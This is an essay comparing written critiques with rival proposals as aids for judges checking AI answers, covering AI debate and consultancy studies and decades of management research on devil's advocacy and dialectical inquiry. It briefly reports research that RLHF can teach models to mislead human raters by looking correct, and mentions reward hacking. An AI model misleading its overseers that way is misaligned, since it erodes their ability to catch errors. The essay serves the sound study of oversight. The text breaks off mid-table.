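# Critique Alone or a Rival Proposal: Which Better Helps Human Judges Catch AI Errors

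## Two ways to challenge an AI's answer

Someone who must accept or reject an AI system's answer can ask another person or AI to challenge it. The challenger may only point out flaws, or may have to give a complete answer of their own, which leaves the decision-maker with two to weigh. Management researchers have compared these methods, called devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, as aids to company planning since 1969. AI researchers now use both, having models write critiques or debate each other, to check work that the checker could not have done.

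### A program with a hidden bug

One programming contest problem gives two whole numbers, n and s, and asks for a tree of n vertices, with a root at the top and the others below it. Each vertex has a subtree, made up of itself and everything beneath it, and the sizes of all the subtrees must add up to s. If no such tree exists, the program must print "No". Otherwise, it must print "Yes" and list the parent of every vertex except the root, keeping the largest number of children under any one vertex as small as possible.

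Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, reproduce a program that the language model Qwen3.5-122B wrote for this exercise. It handles all three sample inputs in the problem statement correctly but fails six of ten hidden tests. One fault is near the top, where the program prints "No" if s is smaller than n. That bound is too low, because the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which comes from hanging all the other vertices directly under the root. The root's subtree then counts n, and the remaining n − 1 subtrees count one each. For the input "3 3", the right output is "No", since three vertices can form only two shapes of tree, with sums of 5 and 6. The program instead prints "Yes" and a tree whose sum is 5.

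Suppose a reviewer who could not have written this program must accept or reject it. A critic that has found the bug gives the reviewer the input "3 3" and the program's output. The reviewer can check that output without knowing tree algorithms, by drawing the two possible trees and adding up the sizes.

A rival proposer supplies a second program, and the reviewer can run both on the same inputs. On "3 3", a correct rival program prints "No" where the AI's program prints "Yes". This disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong, but the reviewer still has to work out which. The reviewer also has to find an input where the programs differ, and the three samples don't help with that. If the rival program contains the same faulty bound, both programs print "Yes" on "3 3", and their agreement looks like confirmation.

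A correct rival has a clear advantage because the reviewer can use it, whereas the failing input only shows that the AI's program is broken. The program is broken in more than one place, so a reviewer who fixed only the bound would still have a bad program. On the input "3 6", for example, where the right answer is a simple chain, tracing the code by hand gives a tree in which vertex 3 is its own parent.

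The critic in this story is hypothetical. In the exchange that Elasky and colleagues recorded, the actual critic missed the error and approved the program, and the judge, a smaller model called Qwen3.5-35B, came up with "3 3" on its own.

### Why the judge needs help

The judge, the person or weaker AI model that decides whether to accept a proposal, usually has little time and less skill than the task requires. Before designing their main study in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) watched students with Python experience check AI-written programs. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers, so the tree program would probably pass their tests.

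Training can make this worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. If raters approve some wrong answers because those answers look right, training rewards the model for looking right. Wen and colleagues describe the result as a gap between what is correct and what looks correct to humans, and they expect this gap to matter more as tasks get harder.

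Researchers use the term scalable oversight for ways of supervising AI systems that keep working when the systems know more than their supervisors. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes two aims within it: a training method that makes honesty the model's best strategy, and a check at the time of use that catches false statements. A challenger could serve either aim, since the judge's verdict can supply the reward in training or settle a single decision.

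The case for challengers is that in many domains it may be easier to find the flaw in a wrong statement than to verify a right one, as *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes in describing debate. In the tree exercise, for example, n can be as large as 100,000 and s as large as 10 billion, which gives about a million billion possible inputs. Nobody can test them all to confirm that the program is right, but a single input that it handles incorrectly is enough to show an error.

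But a challenger's claim helps only to the extent that the judge can check it. An objection might be mistaken or invented, and a judge who could not assess the program may be no better at assessing the objection. "3 3" is easy to check because the arithmetic is trivial. *NYU Code Debates Update Postmortem* describes an experiment that gave judges a harder task. They had no coding experience and had to say which of two outputs a given function would produce, while language models argued for the correct answer half of the time and the incorrect one the other half.

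### The procedures

The two approaches have older counterparts in management research, called devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) counts 52 studies of such techniques since Richard Mason's 1969 study of dialectical inquiry, and says the techniques are meant to expose the assumptions beneath a company's plans. According to a Macmillan textbook, group members using devil's advocacy raise counterarguments, sincere or not, to test an idea. Dialectical inquiry extends this by proposing countersolutions.

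In the full management procedure, the challenger builds the counterplan from assumptions opposed to those of the original plan, and the two sides then debate. A devil's advocate would attack the tree program's assumption about the smallest possible sum, while someone conducting a dialectical inquiry would write another program from a contrary assumption and defend it. Experiments often compare both methods with the expert approach, in which the decision-maker receives one recommendation and no challenge.

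The AI counterpart of the expert approach is consultancy, where one AI argues unopposed for one answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, let the judge question the consultant, and in one version assigned the consultant at random to the correct or the incorrect answer. In open consultancy, the AI argues for whichever answer it chooses. Assigning the answer can make a challenge look better by comparison because, as Elasky and colleagues point out, a consultant that has to defend an answer it would not have chosen is an artificially weak baseline.

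The simplest challenge is a written critique, in which a model lists the flaws it finds in a proposal and the judge reads the critique alongside the proposal. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed as a safety method in 2018, adds an exchange of arguments. It comes in several formats that have little in common.

In assigned-side debate, the experimenter takes a question with two candidate answers and tells each debater which one to defend. The judge then picks an answer. Kenton and colleagues also use a variant they call open debate, where one debater chooses which answer to defend and the other must defend the remaining one.

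Proposer-critic debate starts from a single answer. In the version that Elasky and colleagues use, the proposer writes a solution, and the critic reads it and says whether it agrees. Both then speak simultaneously in two rounds, so neither sees the other's speech from that round before giving its own. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the exchange, then decides whether the solution is correct. The critic is told that it loses if it disputes a solution that the judge finds correct, which gives it a reason not to make up objections. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on training with AI ratings in place of human ones, uses a shorter sequence of solution, critique, rebuttal and verdict.

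In dual-proposer debate, two AIs each produce an answer and argue for it. *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, 2026) has the judge rule on each answer separately, so the judge can rule both right or both wrong.

| Procedure | Must the challenger supply an answer? | Must it oppose? | What does the judge decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
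| Expert approach | No challenger | No challenger | Accept or reject one answer |
| Devil's advocacy | No | Yes | Accept or reject one answer |
| Dialectical inquiry | Yes, a counterplan | Yes | Choose between two |
| Consultancy | No challenger | No challenger | Accept or reject one answer |
| Written critique | No | No | Accept or reject one answer |
| Assigned-side debate | No, the experimenter supplies it | Yes | Choose between two |
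| Proposer-critic debate | No | No | Accept or reject one answer |
| Dual-proposer debate | Yes | No | Rule on each |

The table simplifies slightly. Managers can take parts of both plans, and when a question has two possible answers, a judge working with a consultant is in effect choosing between them, even though only one has an advocate.

The table shows that supplying an answer and having to oppose are separate duties. Devil's advocates and dialectical inquirers must both oppose, but only the inquirers offer a rival proposal, so comparing them comes fairly close to isolating that proposal's effect. Comparing a written critique with an assigned-side debate doesn't isolate it, because both duties differ. The debater defends a rival answer and must argue against the other side even when it is right, while the critic needs no rival answer and is free to approve. Either difference could affect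 the judge's decision.

A judge who must choose between two answers cannot reject both, even in a both-wrong case, where the proposal and its rival are both incorrect. Experimenters who run assigned-side debates usually avoid this problem by making sure one of the two answers is correct, but nobody can guarantee that when two AIs write their own programs.

### Two kinds of error

A judge can go wrong by accepting a wrong proposal (a false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). Research papers usually call these false positives and false negatives. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, counts both errors the same way, so it can hide large differences in how often a judge makes each one.

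Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 70 of them right. A judge who accepts them all is 70% accurate but catches no errors, with 30 false acceptances and no false rejections. A more sceptical judge, who accepts 50 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, is also 70% accurate, with 50 correct acceptances and 20 correct rejections. This judge catches two thirds of the errors but makes 20 false rejections.

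Some studies therefore report macro-F1, the unweighted average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. For right answers, precision (P) is the share of accepted answers that are right, recall (R) is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and F1 is 2PR / (P + R). For wrong answers, the same formula applies, but precision is the share of rejected answers that are wrong and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects.

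For the judge who accepts everything, precision on the right answers is 0.70 and recall is 1, so F1 is 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82. This judge rejects nothing, so F1 on the wrong answers is 0. Macro-F1, the average of the two, is about 0.41. The sceptical judge has an F1 of about 0.77 on the right answers and 0.57 on the wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.67.

Elasky and colleagues chose the measure because the balance of right and wrong answers differs between their tasks, and because a procedure can make judges more or less likely to agree in general. They note that consultancy in particular tends to make judges side with the proposer. A judge who leans towards "correct" scores well on accuracy whenever most answers are correct.

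Macro-F1 still does not show which type of error has changed, so the separate error rates remain necessary. These need careful reading because papers define them differently. Wen and colleagues compute false acceptances as a share of the wrong outputs, so the judge who accepts everything has a rate of 100%. Elasky and colleagues compute them as a share of all verdicts, which would make that judge's rate 30%.

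The two errors also have different consequences. If a person is about to use the tree program, a false acceptance means running broken code, and a false rejection means wasted work. Elasky and colleagues make a similar argument about training, where a false acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while a false rejection merely withholds a reward that a good answer deserved. They therefore consider a challenge that reduces false acceptances worthwhile even if it does nothing to reduce false rejections.

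Neither rate shows when a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues note that most oversight experiments check whether the judge's verdict was right, but few check whether the judge found the real problem. A judge might reject the tree program because a critic misread a harmless line. That verdict would count as correct, but the same judge would presumably reject a good program for an equally bad reason.

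### What a rival could add

One can argue in advance for either kind of challenger. A challenger that must propose a rival answer can't rely on vague doubts, because the judge can inspect its answer too. The rival also gives the judge an alternative to a bad proposal. But writing a correct tree program is much harder than finding one input that breaks an existing program. A challenger that can only find such an input would have to submit a faulty program along with its valid objection, and the judge would have twice as much to read. Seeing two competing answers may also lead the judge to assume that one of them must be right.

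Requiring a challenger to supply a rival answer could plausibly help with some errors and hurt with others. If the AI's proposal is wrong and the rival is right, the judge has a good alternative, provided the judge can recognise it. If both are wrong, the rival may only make it harder to reject both. If the proposal is right, a persuasive rival could lead the judge to reject it, but so could a critic who invents a bug. Does requiring a rival help the judge, and in which of these cases?

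## How managers used devil's advocates and counterplans

Managers often approve a company plan without noticing the assumptions behind it, and dialectical inquiry began as a remedy for this problem. In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, Mason (1969) wrote that a good planning technique should expose a plan's underlying assumptions so that management can reconsider them, and should also suggest new and more relevant ones.

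Mason held that existing techniques often fail these criteria. A devil's advocate can meet the first, for instance by showing that a plan works only if fuel stays cheap. The second is harder to meet by criticism alone, because the advocate's job ends once the assumption looks doubtful. Managers who no longer expect cheap fuel still have to decide what to expect instead. A challenger who plans from the opposite assumption shows them what could follow from it.

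### From one plan to two

Mason adapted the idea from C. West Churchman, whose working paper *Hegelian Inquiring System* (1966) drew on Hegel's philosophy, in which a clash of opposed ideas produces a new one. *An Empirical Study of Problem-Solving Technologies and Conflict-Handling Behavior Modes* (Chanin, 1980) describes Churchman's scheme as reversing the usual order of inquiry. An inquirer starts with a conviction and then picks out the data that support it. A second inquirer does the same with a contrary conviction, and an observer of their clash forms a wider view that makes sense of the disagreement.

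In a company, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Take the plan that the planners recommend.
2. Work out what they must believe about the company and its surroundings for the plan to make sense.
3. Reverse those beliefs, keeping the new set plausible.
4. Go back to the same company data and build the best plan that the reversed beliefs allow.
5. Have an advocate for each plan debate in front of management until they have used every item of data for or against one side.
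6. Let the managers form their own view of the problem and write a new plan from it.

The advocates share one set of data, so neither can win by producing a figure the other hasn't seen. The managers are there to learn from the argument and don't have to pick a winner. The method rests on the principle that people come to understand an issue only by witnessing the strongest possible debate about it. Ian Mitroff, later Mason's main collaborator, put this principle into mathematical form in *A Communication Model of Dialectical Inquiring Systems* (1971).

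### RMK Abrasives

Mason tried the procedure at RMK Abrasives. According to Chanin, RMK wanted its after-tax earnings to grow by at least 10% a year for the next ten years, and it wanted to be earning at least 8% on its assets by the end of that period. The planning department proposed a strategy that rested on ten assumptions, and a counterplan rested on ten different ones. Top managers received both cases in writing and heard advocates present them. In the discussion that followed, the managers reconsidered the company's goals and which of its data were relevant.

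Mason then interviewed the managers and gave them questionnaires. Mason inferred from their answers that they had come to understand the problem more fully and had formed a new set of assumptions, which they turned into a new strategic plan.

*An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) gives a somewhat different account of Mason's field study. In this version, the top executives had already split into two camps with almost completely opposite views of how their company worked, and deadlines left no time to test either side's assumptions. Mason presented both sides himself and showed that every item in a typical set of operating data, such as profit and return on investment, could support either plan. The executives had thought they were arguing about the figures, but they actually disagreed about the assumptions.

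The accounts may be compatible, but they leave it unclear how much of the counterplan came from the procedure itself. If half of the executives already believed in it, Mason mainly had to bring an existing disagreement into the open. An AI told to produce a rival answer is doing something closer to writing a counterplan from scratch, for a position that nobody in the company holds.

Mason's executives had no evidence as decisive as the input "3 3", which proves the tree program wrong. When all the available data fit both plans, a critic can question an assumption but cannot prove it false. A worked-out alternative may then be the most persuasive way to make managers take the doubt seriously.

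The RMK study is weak evidence for the counterplan. It shows that executives may revise their assumptions after hearing a plan and a counterplan, but not that the counterplan was the cause, because no comparable group of managers heard a critique instead. The findings also rest on what the participants told the person who had run the exercise. Cosier, Ruble and Aplin (1978), in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*, objected that field studies had found positive reactions to the technique without demonstrating better plans or better performance. According to Chanin, they also suspected that researchers had coached participants into liking it, and that people were enthusiastic because they thought the project was important.

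They also objected to a second field study, which Mitroff and colleagues ran at the US Census Bureau. It began with 120 volunteers imagining what the Bureau ought to be like in 2000. Only 39 remained by the second phase, and the final report met with moderate approval two and a half years after the start. Those who stayed that long were presumably the ones who liked the process best.

### A bakery chain's expansion plan

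The term devil's advocate comes from the Catholic Church, which has used one when considering a person for sainthood, as David Ellerman notes. In the management procedure, the decision-makers read the critique and then settle on a plan of their own.

An invented example of a bakery chain can show how this differs from dialectical inquiry. Sales in the chain's 20 shops have fallen for two years, while orders from offices, a small part of the business, have doubled. The planners propose to spend $2 million on five more shops, at $400,000 each. They expect each shop to earn $80,000 a year and so pay for itself in five years.

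A devil's advocate finds a weak point in the forecast. The planners have counted all the profit from the new shops as a gain, but some customers will come from the chain's older shops. If a third of the profit is merely moved from those shops, each new shop adds only about $53,000 a year, and the payback takes seven and a half years. The managers can check this objection with a map and a calculator. They may then drop the plan, shrink it or send it back, but nobody has offered them another use for the $2 million.

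A dialectical inquirer first infers the assumptions behind the plan. The planners seem to think that customers left because rival shops were closer, and that office orders are a sideline. The inquirer replaces these with opposing assumptions, that customers left because fewer of them pass any bakery on their way to work, and that office orders are the future of the business. The sales figures fit both sets of assumptions equally well. The counterplan is to open no shops and spend the $2 million on a central kitchen and delivery vans. In the debate, the plan's advocate dismisses the doubled orders as a temporary rise in a tiny business, while the counterplan's advocate presents them as the start of a trend.

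The managers now have a second option, and they can also ask why the customers left, a question the critic did not raise. The critic disputed how much the new shops would add but never asked whether distance was the problem. A sharper critic might have asked, but someone who has to find a different use for the money can hardly avoid the question. After the debate, the managers might choose a plan that neither side proposed, such as opening a single shop in a district that has no bakery and renting kitchen space for six months to see whether office orders keep growing.

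A counterplan takes more work than a critique, though. The critic needs some sales data and perhaps an afternoon, while the inquirer needs prices for ovens and vans, drivers' wages and an estimate of how many offices would order. The managers then have a second set of forecasts to check.

The counterplan could be as bad as the plan. If customers left because the bread got worse, both plans would waste $2 million. Reversing an assumption gives only one of many alternatives, and it doesn't address assumptions nobody noticed, such as that the bread was as good as before. Chanin quotes a similar warning from Churchman that the mere opposition of a thesis and an antithesis does not mean that the inquirer has a broad perspective.

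### Challenging the assumptions directly

Ten years after the RMK study, Mitroff, Emshoff and Kilmann (1979) tried to make Mason's approach more systematic. In *Assumptional Analysis*, they set out a method for planners to uncover the key assumptions behind a policy, analyse their effect and challenge them. They recommended it for ill-structured problems, which are difficult even to define.

Mitroff and Emshoff (1979), in *On Strategic Assumption-Making*, developed a closely related method, which Chanin breaks into four steps. First, participants work back from the existing strategies to the assumptions underneath, partly by considering the people and organisations with a stake in the outcome. Second, they negate those assumptions and see what counterstrategies emerge. Third, they pool the old and new strategies and rate the assumptions by importance and certainty. Fourth, they build a final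 strategy from the assumptions everyone can accept.

The main change from Mason's procedure is that managers compare assumptions directly, rather than as parts of two finished plans. This makes some disagreements cheaper to settle. *Dialectical Approach*, a guide based on Mason and Mitroff's later work, advises groups to rework competing assumptions until both sides can accept them, or to devise simple tests that decide between them. The bakery's managers would probably rate "customers left because rival shops were closer" as both important and uncertain. They could test it by surveying former customers, for much less than the price of a delivery van.

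Chanin found a logical gap in an earlier version of the method, which Emshoff and Mitroff published in 1978. Participants produced counterstrategies in the second step, but the procedure didn't use them to reach the final strategy. The 1979 version fixed this by adding the counterstrategies to the pool. Still, if planners could surface and challenge assumptions without using the counterstrategies, perhaps they didn't need to write them.

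### The dispute of 1981

Richard Cosier, who had led the 1978 critique of the field studies, made a similar suggestion in the *Academy of Management Review* in 1981. Cosier argued that the field evidence for dialectical inquiry was inconclusive and that other studies indicated devil's advocacy might be superior. Cosier thought planners might get the benefits of analysing assumptions without having to specify an alternative course of action.

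Cosier had also offered a reason why a counterplan might do harm. In a 1980 paper that Simko quotes, he and Charles Schwenk suggested that planners who read a critique may be more inclined to develop their own assumptions from the data, while those who read a plan and a counterplan may simply accept the assumptions of one or the other. The bakery's managers, for example, might spend the whole meeting comparing shops with vans without considering the bread.

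Mitroff and Mason replied that the experimenters had not tested the real procedure, and that business policy is largely metaphysical and so beyond the reach of traditional scientific experiments. They developed the second argument in *Business Policy and Metaphysics* (1982), arguing that policy-making takes managers beyond their direct experience and into questions about the nature and structure of reality.

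The second argument is much stronger. In Cosier, Ruble and Aplin's 1978 experiment, each student managed a small simulated business alone. Students in the dialectical condition received a plan and a counterplan written by the researchers, and nobody debated them. In 1982, Mitroff described dialectical inquiry as a learning process in which interested parties discover new alternatives through heated debate, rather than a way to select the best option from a given set. By that standard, the students did very little dialectical inquiry.

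Recruiting professionals could answer part of this complaint, and Cosier and Aplin (1980) had already recruited 32 planners from the charity United Way of America for *A critical view of dialectical inquiry as a tool in strategic planning*. But according to Simko, these planners received their materials by post and worked alone, so they had no debate either.

The appeal to metaphysics is harder to defend. If experiments cannot test planning, then no unfavourable result can count against dialectical inquiry, but it is hard to see how a favourable report from RMK could count for it. In *Further Thoughts on Dialectical Inquiry*, Cosier (1981) insisted that planning research needs controlled experiments, and asked where medicine would be if researchers dismissed every study that lacked real subjects in real settings.

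Mitroff conceded the following year that experimentation may be best for choosing among alternatives once the set is reasonably complete, while dialectical inquiry may be best for finding new ones. A judge who has to accept or reject an AI's finished answer is mostly choosing. So even if Mitroff was right about planning, a counterplan might help that judge less than it helped RMK's managers, who could still rewrite the plan.

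The two sides also disagreed about how to measure success. Cosier's 1978 experiment measured profit. Chanin, who had a stake in the argument because he was developing his own dialectical method, objected that profit depends on how well a company carries out its plan as well as on how good the plan is. He preferred subjective measures, such as whether participants understood the problem better. But people who have spent days on an exercise may well say they learned from it even if it didn't improve their plan. Mason's two criteria suggest a fairer measure. Raters who don't know which procedure a group followed could judge how many of the plan's important assumptions the group exposed and how good its replacements for them were.

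By 1983 the two bodies of evidence barely overlapped, so both sides could be right about what they observed. Chanin (1983), in *An Empirical Examination of Conflict- and Nonconflict-Oriented Problem-Solving Technologies*, pointed out that Cosier's side had studied individuals and left out the debate, while Mitroff's side had studied groups without comparing their method with others. Fjermestad's later review found a matching split in the results, with case and field studies supporting dialectical inquiry and experiments favouring devil's advocacy.

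To support Cosier's view, researchers would have to give groups an open-ended problem and show that those who hear a vigorous critique do as well as those who debate a full counterplan. A tie between two documents that students read alone isn't enough. Mitroff and Mason would have to show that the counterplan groups do better because of the counterplan. Their procedure also includes an explicit list of assumptions, a live debate and many hours of management's attention, all of which a devil's advocate could have too. A fair test would therefore give these to both sets of groups and the counterplan to only one.

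## What the management experiments found

Management researchers tested devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in two kinds of experiment. In one, a single person read a recommendation and a challenge that the researchers had prepared, and then decided. In the other, members of a group argued the case among themselves. Counterplans did better, on the whole, in the groups than among the lone readers. Someone reviewing an AI's answer is usually closer to a lone reader, because one AI has already written the proposal and another may have written the challenge.

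### Reading a challenge alone

Several early experiments, including Cosier's in 1978 and Schwenk and Cosier's in *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods* (1980), measured how well people made financial predictions. *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies* (Chanin and Shapiro, 1982) describes the task. Participants predicted a company's price-earnings ratio (share price divided by earnings per share) from three cues: the current ratio (short-term assets compared with short-term debts), inventory turnover (how quickly the company sells its goods) and the debt-equity ratio (borrowing compared with the owners' stake).

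Psychologists call this type of task multiple-cue probability learning. People make a series of predictions, see the true value after each one, and learn how much weight to give each cue. To compare planning methods, researchers can add an expert's advice about the weights and then a challenge to that advice.

In an invented example, every company has a score from 1 to 5 on each of three cues, with a high debt score meaning it has borrowed little. The expert thinks the current ratio matters most, and advises readers to multiply the three scores by 3, 2 and 1 and add the results. For a company with scores of 5, 3 and 1, that gives 15 + 6 + 1 = 22. A devil's advocate objects that the expert has overrated the current ratio, but suggests no other weights. A dialectical inquirer assumes that debt matters most and reverses the weights to 1, 2 and 3, which gives 5 + 6 + 3 = 14.

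If the true figure is 22, the expert is right and either kind of challenge can only do harm. If it is 14, a reader who trusts the expert is off by 8. The devil's advocate has at least warned this reader, and the dialectical inquirer has supplied the right rule. If all three cues deserve a weight of 2, the true figure is 18, and the plan and the counterplan are each off by 4. A reader could then do well by averaging the two predictions, but a judge can't average two faulty computer programs.

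The feedback also makes this task easier than overseeing an AI. After a few companies, the reader can see whose weights work, but a judge who accepts a faulty program may not discover the fault for months.

Chanin and Shapiro favoured dialectical methods but acknowledged that in these laboratory studies dialectical inquiry had done worse than devil's advocacy and the expert approach, or at best equally well. In one of the studies, *Inquiry Method, Goal Difficulty, and Context Effects on Performance* (1980), Cosier had people make decisions in three contexts and found no significant overall difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. However, the context seemed to matter for dialectical inquiry, which would make sense if a counterplan helps mainly when its assumptions fit the situation.

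In a 1982 experiment, Charles Schwenk found that every form of challenge beat the expert's advice alone when the plan's assumptions were the opposite of the truth. This case favours a challenger most because people who read only the expert's advice have nothing to warn them that it is wrong. When the assumptions hold, those readers already have the right advice, so a challenger has little to add and may talk them out of it.

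Whether a challenge improves the judge's accuracy therefore depends on how often proposals are wrong. Let q be the share of proposals that are wrong, b the increase in the judge's chance of rejecting a wrong proposal, and c the decrease in the judge's chance of accepting a right one. The challenge improves accuracy only if qb > (1 − q)c. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong. If a challenger leads the judge to reject an additional 20% of the wrong answers, the judge gains 6 correct verdicts. If it also leads the judge to reject an additional 10% of the right answers, the judge loses 7, for a net loss of one correct verdict. An experiment that tests only bad plans can measure b but not c.

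Professional planners did no better with a counterplan. Cosier and Aplin randomly assigned 32 United Way planners to dialectical inquiry or one of three other conditions, and each planner wrote a report on the same case. The dialectical inquiry reports were generally of lower quality than the others. For example, the devil's advocacy reports reflected a significantly more appropriate degree of risk than the dialectical inquiry reports did.

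The planners knew their subject, and writing a report is closer to real work than predicting a ratio. But if the four groups were of equal size, each had only eight people. A comparison between two groups that small would find a medium effect (half a standard deviation) statistically significant only about 15% of the time. So the study could easily have missed real differences, and those it did detect may look larger than they are.

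*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (Schwenk, 1984) came closer to the situation of someone reviewing an AI's answer. Participants read about a company, listed alternative strategies for it and made a recommendation. Some received only an expert's report, while others received the report and a challenge to it using one of the two methods. Each treatment came either in writing or on videotape. A control group got no help.

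A written critique (devil's advocacy) reduced the expert report's influence on people's final recommendations, but a counterplan (dialectical inquiry) did not. This fits Cosier and Schwenk's earlier suggestion that people who read a plan and a counterplan may simply adopt one side's assumptions. People who read a critique also came up with more strategic alternatives than those who read a counterplan or only the expert's report.

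The result is promising for critics, because a judge who relies too heavily on the AI's answer will miss its errors. But the experiment measured how far people moved away from the expert, which is an improvement only if the expert is wrong. A critic who weakens a judge's trust in every answer will also lead the judge to reject correct ones.

Some kinds of help also narrowed people's thinking. Participants who had the written critique, the videotaped counterplan or the videotaped expert suggested fewer changes to individual functions of the business, such as marketing or production, than the control group did. The written critique therefore appears to have drawn attention to the company's overall strategy and away from its details. Similarly, a code reviewer might focus on an AI critic's objection to a program's overall method and overlook a faulty line.

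Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, questioned whether the early experiments had applied the two methods properly. Much of the research had used the multiple-cue task, with inconclusive results, and their own data suggested that the order in which people received the material could affect the outcome.

If the counterplan always follows the plan, an order effect could bias the comparison. The counterplan has an unfair advantage if readers give most weight to what they read last, and a disadvantage if first impressions dominate. Researchers can deal with this by reversing the order for half of the readers. Cosier's 1980 experiment found a different order effect, in which performance depended on the sequence of the three contexts.

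Another drawback of the multiple-cue task is that it gives a counterplan little chance to expose hidden assumptions, which is what Mason designed it to do. All three cues are on the page and the only uncertainty is how much each one matters, so nobody can discover that the planners have overlooked a fourth. The poor results are therefore weak evidence about that purpose, but they are more informative about whether people choose better when given a second option, which is the question for a judge who receives two AI answers.

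### Arguing the case in a group

When groups did the arguing, researchers often compared the two methods with consensus, in which members discuss a problem freely until they agree. According to Fjermestad, consensus groups that follow no set procedure often do worse than groups that follow one. Some members say too little, the group settles on an answer before exploring alternatives, and nobody examines the ideas critically.

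Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986). Both kinds of challenge beat consensus, and dialectical inquiry brought better assumptions to the surface than devil's advocacy did, which was the improvement Mason had hoped for. This supports the view that people examine a plan's assumptions more closely when they have to build another plan on different ones.

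A second experiment involved middle managers who were advancing quickly in their careers and worked on strategic planning. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) again found that both kinds of challenge led to better decisions than consensus, and managers who used them reported reconsidering their own assumptions and recommendations more. This time the two methods did not differ.

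The managers were less willing to accept their group's decision after a structured argument than after a consensus discussion. This is a problem for a company, because the people who make a plan often have to carry it out. It matters less to a lone judge, who has nobody to persuade. Lower acceptance could even be useful if it means members remember the objections to the plan they chose, but a company would still have to persuade them to work on it.

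With all three methods, the managers made better decisions, reconsidered more, reacted more favourably and took less time as they gained experience. Most people who oversee AI will make many such decisions, so an experiment that tests them once may understate how much either kind of challenge can help them later.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, examined why argument helps. A group could do well simply because its strongest member takes over, so they compared each group's work with what its members had produced individually. Consensus groups did not significantly outperform their average member. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did, and their recommendations were better than their best member's. Only the dialectical inquiry groups also produced better assumptions than their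 best member.

These gains came from people who brought their own knowledge to the argument. A lone judge may learn a good deal from reading an exchange between two AIs, but the group results don't show that reading an argument works as well as taking part in one.

#### A business game

Chanin and Shapiro thought standard laboratory conditions were unsuitable for studying methods based on conflict. Their experiment used the Executive Game, in which teams run competing manufacturers. They randomly assigned 200 final-year undergraduates to 51 teams, most with a president and three vice presidents. Each team made 12 quarterly decisions, one a week, and wrote strategic plans that it could revise after the first and second simulated years.

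In the dialectical teams, the three vice presidents each wrote a plan from the same company data but with conflicting assumptions. They had up to 12 minutes to present their plans and another 12 to debate them. The team then agreed on a set of assumptions and based its final decision on them. The devil's advocacy teams wrote one plan, presented it, criticised it and revised it. The control teams could work however they liked.

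The dialectical teams sold an average of 635,000 units, compared with 599,000 for the devil's advocacy teams. Their cost per unit was also lower, at $27.64 compared with $28.80, and both differences were statistically significant. Average profits were around $1 million for the dialectical teams, $808,000 for the devil's advocacy teams and $438,000 for the control teams. Students in the two challenge conditions scored about equally on tests about the game, and better than the control students. Chanin and Shapiro concluded that the dialectical method was clearly better than no set method, but they found no stable advantage over devil's advocacy.

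The experiment's design weakens even this conclusion. The researchers assigned whole class sections to a method, and each of the six simulated industries appears to have contained teams from only one section, so teams competed with others that used the same method. A price war can reduce the profits of every team in an industry, whatever their planning method. In effect, the experiment compared two industries per method, which is far weaker evidence than 51 independent teams would provide.

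The control teams were also more loosely organised, without the other teams' departments, so some of the difference in profit may come from the division of labour. In each dialectical team, three people wrote complete plans, which probably took more work than writing and criticising one. An AI developer who asks for a rival answer similarly uses extra computing time, which could go to more critiques instead.

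Researchers returned to the Executive Game nine years later. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments, one with undergraduates and one with experienced managers, in which dialectical inquiry left companies better positioned for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did. Participants were also more satisfied with dialectical inquiry, contrary to earlier findings. One would expect a second plan to help with long-term positioning, because a company that has found a flaw in its strategy still needs another strategy.

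#### When critique did better in groups

Groups did not always do better with a counterplan. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) gave a case problem to groups that met either face to face or through computers. Groups in the devil's advocacy condition developed and considered more alternative solutions, and chose a better recommendation, than those in the dialectical inquiry or expert conditions.

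Groups thought of more alternatives after hearing a critique than after hearing a counterplan. This may be because a counterplan leads the group to choose between two plans, while a critique leaves it to come up with an alternative itself. Schwenk had found the same pattern in 1984 among people who read the material alone.

Computer-mediated groups considered more alternatives than face-to-face groups and were more satisfied with the process, but they needed more rounds of voting to agree. They may have found it easier to add ideas when nobody had to wait to speak, but harder to settle on one. Human reviewers who work online as a panel may likewise list more possible problems without reaching a verdict.

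This study also used a different comparison condition from Schweiger and colleagues. Consensus groups start with a problem and discuss it until they agree on an answer, while people in the expert condition start with someone else's recommendation. A person judging an AI's answer also starts with a recommendation, so comparisons with the expert condition are more informative about oversight. A method could beat consensus just by getting quiet members to speak, which wouldn't help a judge working alone.

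### Adding up the evidence

The table sets out how the two kinds of challenge compared with each other in the main experiments.

| Experiment | How participants worked | Which challenge did better? |
|---|---|---|
| Cosier (1980) | Alone | Neither overall |
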